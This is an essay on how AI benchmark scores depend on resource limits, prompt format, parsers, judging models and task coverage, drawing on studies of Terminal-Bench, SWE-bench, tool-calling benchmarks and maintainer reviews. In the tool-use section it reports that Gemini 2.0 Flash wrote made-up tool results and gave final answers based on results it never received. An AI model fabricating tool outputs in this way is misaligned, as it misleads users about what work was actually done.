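Anthropic measured the effect of computing resources in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own allowance of memory and processor power. The operator sets both the amount the container is guaranteed and the limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic initially set both to the benchmark's recommended amount, so a momentary rise in memory use could end an attempt. Up to 6 percent of tasks failed because of such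 infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The official leaderboard used a service that let containers briefly exceed their allowance.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark in six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. Three of the configurations show the pattern:

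| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain must have come from something else.

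Anthropic found that generous resource limits let agents use approaches that were impossible under tighter ones, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests. In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves, which takes far less memory.

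In Lovett's terms, surviving a brief memory spike is an access skill at most, so a little extra memory removes an irrelevant barrier, just as extra time does on an exam not meant to test speed. Much more memory changes which solutions can succeed, and whether that matters depends on the claim being made. A company that runs agents on small, cheap machines wants to know which model can work within a tight limit, while one with large servers would learn more from the test without a limit.

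Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher shutdown limit, far enough apart to prevent false failures but close enough that scores at the two levels "fall within noise of each other". For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a limit of three times the recommended amount reasonable. However, this rule is easier to satisfy when the test is noisier. A p-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the extra memory had no effect, and scores across the moderate range of configurations still differed by almost 2 points. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and then run enough attempts to rule out a larger one.

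The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. The effect on Terminal-Bench also varied in size between Anthropic's models, so resources can change the gaps between models as well as their scores. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless they know the configurations matched.

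Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. They gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors come from models that refuse a task or exceed their output limit.

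Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and also had trouble staying within its output limit. A setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but the maintainers had not switched it on.

With limits this generous, an agent that needs ten minutes gets the same credit as one that needs seven hours. The score therefore no longer reflects efficiency, so a buyer has to look at time and cost separately.

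The maintainers also changed their version numbering to show users what they need to repeat. Documentation corrections don't affect old scores, and if only the scorer changes, users can regrade saved attempts. New tasks, tools, prompts or resource limits require new runs, so giving an agent more memory changes the test just as giving it another tool does.

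## Are prompt and format effects differences in ability or faults in scoring?

Regrading saved attempts also helps explain why the same language model can get very different scores on two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words or punctuation. If the gap disappears when someone grades the saved replies more carefully, the scorer caused it; otherwise, the prompt changed what the model did.

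### Colons, spaces and synonyms

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested formatting changes that don't alter a prompt's meaning, such as dropping the colon after "Passage" or numbering the options with Roman numerals instead of letters. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between a model's best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

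Giving every model the same prompt doesn't treat them equally, because the format that works better for one model often works worse for another. When one of two formats was better for the first model, it was also better for the second only 56 to 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues reworded the instructions themselves, using 20 models and 39 tasks. When they replaced "excludes" with "lacks", Flan-T5-large's performance fell by 28 percent on average, while that of the larger Flan-T5-XL rose by 46 percent. On another task, T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under a paraphrase. That example is extreme, because the researchers picked the two instructions whose model rankings agreed least, from a pool averaging about 175 per task, and tested each on only 100 examples. But the choice of instruction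 made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-generated paraphrases.

### One set of answers, two accuracies

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which gas plants absorb, and the right answer is B, carbon dioxide. If a model answers "oxygen" under one wording and "carbon dioxide" under another, the wording affected how well it answered the question. If the prompt asked for a letter and the model writes "carbon dioxide", it solved the problem but didn't follow the format. If the prompt asked only for the answer but the parser looks for a letter, the parser rejects a correct reply. The reply is the same in the last two cases, so an evaluator also has to read the prompt to tell whether the error was the model's or the parser's.

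Suppose the model answers 100 such questions. A strict parser accepts only the right letter with nothing around it. A lenient parser takes the first option letter it finds, or matches the text of an option if there is no letter.

| Reply | Number | Strict parser | Lenient parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right letter alone | 58 | Pass | Pass |
| Right, but in a sentence or in words | 14 | Fail | Pass |
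| Wrong, but names the right letter first ("B is tempting, but it's C") | 4 | Fail | Pass |
| Wrong in any other way | 24 | Fail | Fail |

A person reading the 100 replies would count 72 right answers. The score is 58 percent with the strict parser and 76 percent with the lenient one. If the tester then adds "reply with the letter only" to the prompt and the model gives the same 72 right answers, 70 of them as bare letters, its strict score rises by 12 points although its ability has not changed.

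Let $p$ be the true share of right answers, $a$ the share of right answers that the scorer rejects and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The score is then

$$s = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b .$$

For the strict parser, $a$ is 14/72 and $b$ is zero. For the lenient one, $a$ is zero and $b$ is 4/28. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two models, the gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by $1-a-b$, so a moderately bad scorer shrinks the gap but keeps the order. The order can change when $a$ or $b$ differs between the models. If a wordier model gets 75 percent right but the strict parser marks 30 percent of those right answers wrong, it scores 52.5 percent, below the first model's 58.

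A forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes a joint exercise in late 2024 in which American, British and Singaporean government institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on the same model and got different results. The institutes traced the discrepancy to differences in output parsing and token limits.

### How much of the effect better scoring removes

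Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring causes most of the prompt sensitivity that earlier researchers reported. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompts each, and compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by a judging model. The judge is given the question and decides whether the model's reply means the same as the correct answer.

Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table gives the average rank correlation between prompts, where 1 means every prompt ranks the models the same way. Each row uses the same models for both methods.

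| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Judging model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The last row supports their argument particularly well. MATH's usual scorer checks whether simplified expressions are equivalent, so it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. It therefore left little prompt sensitivity for the judge to remove.

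But on the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues changed how the model answered as well as how its answers were graded. The usual method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, while their judge reads a written answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write. Sclar and colleagues also found sensitivity to prompt format under two scoring methods. The median gap was 7.5 points when they compared probabilities, and between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, when they required the written reply to begin with the expected answer. In the second test, replies often matched none of the valid options, which fits a formatting failure better than a misunderstanding of the question.

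Hua and colleagues found that some prompt effects remained when human annotators did the scoring. For each benchmark, annotators graded one model's replies to 50 questions under all twelve prompts. On 73 percent of the questions overall, the replies were either all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was only 52 percent, so for nearly half of those questions at least one prompt changed whether the model answered correctly. Average accuracy can hide these changes, because the score stays the same if a new prompt leads the model to get five more questions right and five others wrong. A model may assign almost equal probability to two answers, in which case a trivial change of wording can change which one it gives.

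Better scoring therefore removed most of the variation in these models' averages but not in their answers to particular questions. The remaining variation matters much less to someone who only wants an average over many questions than to a user with one question. The result comes from small or older models, the newest from April 2025, on questions that need no tools.

### Recent models and larger changes of format

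Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with a larger change of format. Five models answered the same questions twice, once with the multiple-choice options and once without. Three of the benchmarks measure safety properties and the fourth, MMLU, measures academic knowledge:

| Benchmark | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
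| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| BBQ (avoiding social stereotypes) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format also changed which model came first. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.6 with the options (57.1 versus 42.1 percent) but lower without them (60.0 versus 75.0 percent).

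A parser graded the multiple-choice replies and a judging model graded the others, so these gaps include differences in scoring. If the judging model inflated scores equally on every benchmark, MMLU scores should also have risen without options, but they fell. This isn't conclusive, because each benchmark had its own judging instructions. The forum post reported a gap of 16.2 points on BBQ, but the paper reports 4.8. Both give 99.2 percent as the score without options, so only the multiple-choice score was corrected.

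Part of the gap on MMLU probably reflects a real difference between recognizing and producing an answer. A model that can't recall a date may still rule out three impossible ones. The two formats test different skills in that case, so neither the parser nor the model is at fault. Another part of the gap comes from mistakes in conversion. Three of the 50 MMLU questions referred to options that were no longer there, and leaving them out reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered without a scaffold.

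### A scaffold that dropped the options

Gringras's main experiment tested whether scaffolds make models less safe. It ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both without a scaffold and in three different ones. In one scaffold, map-reduce, the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, from 75.9 percent without a scaffold to 68.6 percent. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points.

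Gringras then recorded what each call in the map-reduce scaffold received. Of the 150 input questions, 75 contained answer-option markers. Almost none of the smaller questions sent to the workers did: 0 of 150 for the first worker, 3 of 148 for the second and 5 of 125 for the third. The workers were answering open questions without being told that the final call had to choose a letter.

To see how much this mattered, Gringras gave the workers the options again on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows the number of safe answers.

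| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus recovered 29 of the 32 answers it had lost, and Llama recovered none. Together the five models recovered 103 of the 173 safe answers they had lost, or about 60 percent. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than that of the earlier forum post, which said that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The restored prompt also included an instruction for the workers to take the options into account, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing options from other effects of the scaffold. It also covers only two of the four benchmarks.

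The scorer correctly compared the letter from the final call with the key. But the scaffold had already changed the question, so the lower score is weak evidence that the models had become more biased or less truthful. A company using map-reduce on customers' questions would rarely have answer options to lose, but it should still check what each call receives, because the same step might drop a condition such as "I am allergic to penicillin".

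### When the scaffold misreads a tool call

Agents also depend on a parser while they work, because the scaffold has to recognize each tool call in the model's output before running it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied this with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, using models mostly from the GPT-4o generation.

In Gurram's scaffold, a model writes a line beginning "Action" to call a tool and a line beginning "Final Answer" to finish. If a reply contains both, the parser takes the final answer and never runs the action. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually wrote both in the same reply, with a made-up result, so it ran no tool in 94 percent of its checkable attempts.

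Two scorers graded the same 306 attempts. The first passed an answer if it shared certain words or an opening phrase with a stored reference. The references only described the tasks, for example "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an answer could pass by naming the city even if it gave the wrong temperature. Like ComtradeBench's original scorer, this one didn't check whether answers were correct. The second scorer checked which tools had run, with what inputs, and whether the values in the answer matched what the correct tool call returned. Gemini scored 63.4 percent with the first scorer and 5.6 percent with the second.

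The 5.6 percent figure is the better description of what happened, but it doesn't isolate Gemini's ability to use tools. A scaffold that ran the action first might have produced a much higher score. The interface certainly mattered for Qwen2.5-14B, which called tools in 61 percent of attempts in this scaffold and in 93.5 percent when it could use its built-in function calling to return calls as structured data. Still, Gemini reported results it had never received, which would be a failure even with a better parser.

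Poor scoring can also hide the effect of an experiment. Gurram changed one input in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, and compared 1,085 such attempts with normal attempts at the same tasks. The change raised the measured error rate by 22 points under the scorer that checked the tools, but by only 2.5 points under a panel of three judging models. Under the word-matching rule, the error rate fell by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still shared words with the reference.

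### Checking benchmark scorers against people

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the official scores of four tool-calling benchmarks with the verdicts of three experts. The experts read the whole record of each attempt, including the tool calls and their results, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. One agent attempted the tasks from τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, and another attempted the rest.

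| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks checked | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Final database and required statements | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Judging model, by claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Judging model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All four | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

The overall figure of 18.5 percent doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. Vaghasiya and colleagues give the direction of the errors only for τ²-Bench, where the scorer failed eight successful attempts (7.1 percent of tasks) and passed three unsuccessful ones (2.7 percent). Some of these errors cancel, so the agent's score was too low by five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points.

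In one of the eight, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708. The scorer failed the attempt, even though the database was right, because it checked for the text "1628", a total that included the flights being cancelled. In one of the three false passes, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred him to a human without doing anything else. The attempt passed because the expected database was also unchanged.

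BFCL's error rate may differ from the audit result of Zhang, Motaali and colleagues because BFCL scores tasks in more than one way. They found no mistakes when they gave one of the benchmark's scorers prepared calls, but that scorer only compares a call with a specification. BFCL's longer tasks also compare the state of a simulated system with an expected state, and a difference in punctuation or in an irrelevant field can make an attempt fail.

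These rates depend on the agent as well as the benchmark, because a different agent might make mistakes that the scorer catches more or less often. Vaghasiya and colleagues also present their own benchmark, whose verdicts matched the experts' 95.5 percent of the time. They don't treat this as a controlled comparison, because their benchmark used different tasks and models.

The software tests that score SWE-bench can fail in the same two ways. If a bug report asks for a clearer error message and the test accepts only the exact sentence the project's developers chose, a correct repair with different wording fails. If 10 percent of the tasks have tests like this, a model that solves every problem on its own will score about 90 percent. A model that remembers the published repairs from its training can score higher, so scores above that level can reflect memory rather than skill.

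### Judging models make mistakes too

A judging model can identify a correct answer in unexpected wording, which makes it an attractive replacement for a rigid parser. This worked well for Hua and colleagues, whose judges were given a short reply and the correct answer. Judging an agent is harder because the evidence may be spread over dozens of tool calls and there may be no written correct answer.

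Two graders who usually pass everything will agree often by luck, so researchers correct for this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two graders each pass 90 percent of attempts at random, they agree 82 percent of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). An observed agreement of 90 percent then gives a kappa of only 0.44. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. He chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the share in the whole field may be different.

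Judging models are also sensitive to prompts. Gurram compared their verdicts on 100 attempts with the majority vote of three human annotators, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge and prompt. Rewording the instructions for a single judge could change kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. An evaluator who uses a judge to make scores less sensitive to the tested model's prompt may therefore make them sensitive to the judge's prompt.

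Even the annotators were a poor standard in this case. They agreed closely with one another, but they had seen only the vague references. When their majority disagreed with the scorer that checked the tools, the tool results supported the scorer in 16 of 18 cases and the annotators in none. Agreement between graders, human or not, is weak evidence of accuracy if they all lack the information needed to spot a mistake.

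In each run of LiveMCPBench, a judging model writes new criteria for every task, then grades the attempt against them. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same setup 23 times and got scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with an average of 69.4 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69.4 percent chance of passing, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and it would be smaller if some tasks always passed or always failed. The scores therefore varied about as much as they would if the result of every task were random. The agent also ran afresh each time, so the judge accounts for only part of this variation. Grading one saved set of attempts 23 times would measure the judge's part.

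### When the format is part of the ability

An agent that books meetings through a calendar program has to call the program correctly. If the program requires "duration_minutes" and the agent sends "duration", the meeting isn't booked, however well the agent understood the request. Counting the failed call as a success would overstate the agent's ability to do the job.

The agent also needs a fair chance to know the format. Gurram's scaffold listed the tools but not the names of their inputs, and some models got those names wrong. A programmer would look them up in the documentation. Without the documentation, the test partly measures guessing, so the errors are weak evidence about an agent that normally has it. The evaluator should ask whether the test specified the format and whether anything outside the test requires it. For example, a person can understand the reply "carbon dioxide (B)",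 but a program that expects one letter may fail on it.

It often helps to report success at the first attempt separately from success after a correction. Vaghasiya and colleagues' benchmark does this, and it lets an agent read the error message from a failed call before trying again. Someone whose software allows retries can use the second figure.

Even a strict scorer has to accept some variation. For example, Gurram's scorer accepts different ways of writing dates and times. He tested 20 such choices by changing them one at a time, and none changed the average accuracy of 46.8 percent by more than 2.7 points or altered the ranking of the models. This check requires only regrading, and it shows readers whether a result depends on a debatable rule.

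### Which prompts to use, and which parser to repair

Suppose model A scores 70 percent with every prompt, while model B scores 80 percent with half of the prompts and 50 percent with the rest. A has the higher average, 70 to 65, but B scores higher with its best prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different ways of summarizing scores for different readers. The developer of a general model should care about the average and how much scores vary, because users will phrase their requests in many ways. A company building one product can choose the prompt, so the best score matters more.

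The average across prompts also suits comparisons of models apart from any product, provided that the tester publishes the prompts. If a parser exists only in the test and rejects right answers, the tester should repair it, unless the claim is about following formats. A score for a product should come from the prompt that the product uses, or from requests like those its customers make. If the product's own parser rejects a right answer, the attempt should count as a failure, because the customer never sees the answer.

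Estimating the most a model can do requires the best prompt. For such an estimate, rejecting right answers is a more dangerous scoring error than accepting wrong ones, because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

Averaging over prompts doesn't correct a parser that makes the same mistake with all of them. In the example of the 100 questions, if the model were equally wordy under twelve prompts, the strict parser's average would still be 58 percent when the true figure was 72. Reading some of the rejected replies would reveal the problem. If the evaluator reads 30 of the 42 and finds that 10 are right, the estimate becomes

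$$58 + 42 \times \frac{10}{30} = 72 \text{ percent.}$$

With another parser, the evaluator would also have to read some of the accepted replies. She should repeat the check for each model, because a parser that works for one model may reject many correct answers from another.

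## Do the tasks cover the ability that is named?

Even an error-free parser grades only the tasks that someone chose. An evaluator whose tasks all come from one part of the ability can still overclaim, whether they give every model the same plain interface, test products exactly as customers run them, or search hundreds of configurations for the best score. A written validity argument will reveal the missing coverage only if someone has listed what the ability includes.

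### From a domain to a set of tasks

Content evidence is evidence that the tasks represent the ability named in the claim. To collect it, an evaluator defines the domain, lists its parts, samples tasks from each part and has experts check the sample against the list.

Suppose a company wants to test an AI office assistant. It reviews a month of requests to its human assistants and finds that 30 percent concern scheduling, 40 percent letters, 20 percent finding documents and 10 percent expenses. For a test of 200 tasks, it would then draw 60 scheduling requests, 80 letters, 40 document searches and 20 expense requests at random from that month. Finally, experienced assistants read the tasks and point out what is missing. They might notice that the company picked a quiet month with no angry customers, so none of the 80 letters answers a complaint.

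If $w_k$ is the share of the work in part $k$ and $p_k$ the agent's success rate there, its success rate over the whole job is

$$P = \sum_k w_k p_k .$$

Now suppose the test covers only some parts, which make up a share $W$ of the work, and the agent succeeds on a share $p_T$ of that work. All that follows about the whole job is

$$W p_T \;\le\; P \;\le\; W p_T + (1 - W).$$

If scheduling requests make up 30 percent of a job, an agent that succeeds at 80 percent of them could succeed at anywhere from 24 to 94 percent of the whole job. Testing another thousand scheduling tasks would make the 80 percent estimate more precise, but the range would still be 70 points wide. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to test the other parts of the job or show that success at scheduling predicts success at them.

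### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark builders handle these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences and used a keyword search to narrow them to 2,189. A language model then removed clearly off-topic papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

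One expert coded each paper with a questionnaire about the concept, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second expert repeated the work for 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. That is only moderate, so the percentages are approximate:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Chooses at least some tasks because the data were easy to get | 39.3% |
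| Chooses all of its tasks that way | 12.3% |
| Samples at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Bean and colleagues considered 47.8 percent of the definitions in the first row contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a definition that researchers widely accept. The figure in the last row is also generous, because it includes builders who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2 percent of the papers compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

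Using whatever data is available can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that pupils take without calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

They also examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They have reservations about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

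The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Many of the agent benchmarks that developers now report are too recent to be in it.

### Nine coding benchmarks in current use

Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, studied newer benchmarks, the nine for coding that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used in their reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. For each, they looked for the ability it was meant to measure and the metrics its builders used. They dropped one from this part of the study because its introductory blog post gave too little information.

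Of the remaining eight benchmarks, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual explicitly stated an ability. The researchers inferred the abilities for the other six from the tasks, with labels such as "software development capability" and "web development capability". Seven of the eight benchmarks reduce the ability to a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's solution meets the acceptance criteria. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, has a browser agent test web applications and reports the share of workflows that succeed. Two of the seven also report scores based on written criteria for qualities such as good tests or maintainable code.

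A single pass rate would summarize performance reasonably well if the tasks covered every part of software engineering in the right proportions. Adding more metrics to a narrow set of tasks wouldn't make the set broader. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem than the single number, because readers can't judge how well the tasks cover an ability that nobody has defined.

Berndt and colleagues write that they found "potential validity threats without establishing that any benchmark is invalid". They did not systematically check how builders had validated their benchmarks, so they may have missed existing evidence. Some of the broad labels are Berndt and colleagues' own. The builders of SWE-bench Pro never claimed to measure a "software development capability", so it would be unfair to criticize them for failing to cover it. The criticism does apply to anyone who cites the score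 as evidence of that capability.

### What a repaired bug shows about software engineering

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real projects. According to Epoch AI, the scorer runs tests that failed before the model's patch and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

Berndt and colleagues name understanding requirements, designing software, reviewing code and maintaining systems as activities that passing tests may not reveal. With a few more everyday duties added, the comparison looks like this:

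| Part of the work | What a test-passing repair shows |
|---|---|
| Deciding which problems deserve attention | Nothing, because the task supplies the problem |
| Finding out what users need | Little, because the agent has a fixed report and nobody to ask |
| Designing a system | Little, because the system already exists |
| Finding a fault and changing the code | A good deal, for faults that the tests detect |
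| Keeping other features working | As much as the project's tests cover |
| Writing tests and documentation | Nothing, because the scorer runs its own tests and ignores documentation |
| Writing code that others can easily maintain | Nothing directly |
| Reviewing code and answering reviewers | Nothing |
| Looking after the software for years | Nothing, because the attempt ends with one patch |

Other benchmarks cover some of these rows. In SWE-Atlas, the agent answers questions about a codebase in 124 tasks, writes tests in 90, and reorganizes code without changing what it does in 70. In Vibe Code Bench, the agent builds whole web applications. But in all these benchmarks, someone else has already chosen the agent's task.

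In practice, choosing the right problem to solve matters a great deal. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data. Its open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that he still often sees AI-generated code that is technically correct but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. This is one maintainer's experience, and he believes most of the new requests came from people who gave an agent a short prompt and barely checked the result. The requests may therefore reflect how those people used agents more than what agents can do.

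Reviewers also care about what happens around the code, most of which a hidden test can't detect. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries. Their willingness to review an AI-written change depended on whether it had a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project and checks beyond the automatic ones. They also wanted a contributor who answers questions and someone who takes responsibility after the merge.

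### Would maintainers accept the patches?

METR (2026) measured part of what the tests leave out. It asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent of them.

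METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68. If maintainers approve patches for 34 percent of the tasks, the adjusted rate is 50 percent. This correction assumes that maintainers reject good patches by models as often as good patches by people, and that they never approve bad ones. The baseline comes from only 47 human repairs, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent, which would put the adjusted rate between 42 and 62 percent. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

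After the adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores. Maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests.

Some of these patches did not fix the bug, or broke something else. In those cases the scorer misjudged whether the code worked, which is what it is supposed to measure, and better tests could catch such errors. In other cases the patch worked, but the maintainers found the code too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions. No number of functional tests can catch these problems, because they only check what the program does. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, so a benchmark that ignores quality favours some models over others.

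The approval rates are not an upper limit on what the models could do, because each model had one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. Unlike in ordinary review, maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, also found that missing tests were the most common fault. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human developers' tests in 38 percent of its runs. METR staff then read 15 of its patches and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. These four could still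 save someone time, since the reviewers estimated that a person could fix them in 26 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours for the typical task.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) turns reviewers' demands into a second set of tests. For example, if a reviewer insisted that a change stay compatible with older code, one test checks the repair and another checks compatibility. Many repairs passed the first kind of test but failed the second. This approach works only for demands that someone can express as a program.

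Evidence from everyday use looks more favourable. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 pull requests that agents opened between May and July 2025. Projects merged about 80 percent of them. This figure is compatible with METR's. In 79 percent of the cases, a single developer read the agent's code, made any needed fixes and merged it, so the merged version was often partly human work. The developers could also choose which jobs to give an agent.

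A merge is an imperfect standard too, because some projects accept code that others would send back. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5 percent of the agents' pull requests, and many of those introduced new problems that an automatic code checker could detect. Neither study shows how often developers later had to undo or repair the merged code.

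### Realistic tasks and automatic scoring

Benchmark builders have good reasons for leaving so much out. A test suite can grade a thousand attempts overnight and gives the same patch the same result every time. No comparable program can reliably judge whether documentation is clear.

The need for automatic scoring also affects which tasks get into a benchmark. METR's 2025 study used only issues for which the original developer had written tests, and METR suspects that these issues are more clearly defined than most. Developers write such tests to check one specific change, and OpenAI notes that they can reject other valid solutions.

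The same pressure affects METR's time-horizon tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, and quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring makes the tasks less open-ended. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents, it seldom has to ration a scarce resource, and few tasks penalize mistakes. These differences are reasons to doubt that a one-hour horizon means an hour of ordinary work, but they don't show how large the gap is.

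Xuan and colleagues mapped a selection of interactive benchmarks and found that most graded task success but few graded recovery from errors or robustness, although both could have been graded from the logs.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to cover more with FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and defined what they would accept for each. Ordinary tests check the program's behaviour. The scorer also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Other rules limit how much of the project the agent may change, and a judging model grades style.

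In one task, the agent has to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text, so a test of the program's output would pass. The patch fails the maintainer's rules because if someone later changes where the function sends its messages, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have merged the patch and mentioned the point in a comment. As a benchmark covers more of the work, its scores depend more on such individual judgments.

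Wider coverage also takes a lot of work. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in all. Cognition, which owns the benchmark and sells a coding agent, keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the scoring. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info".

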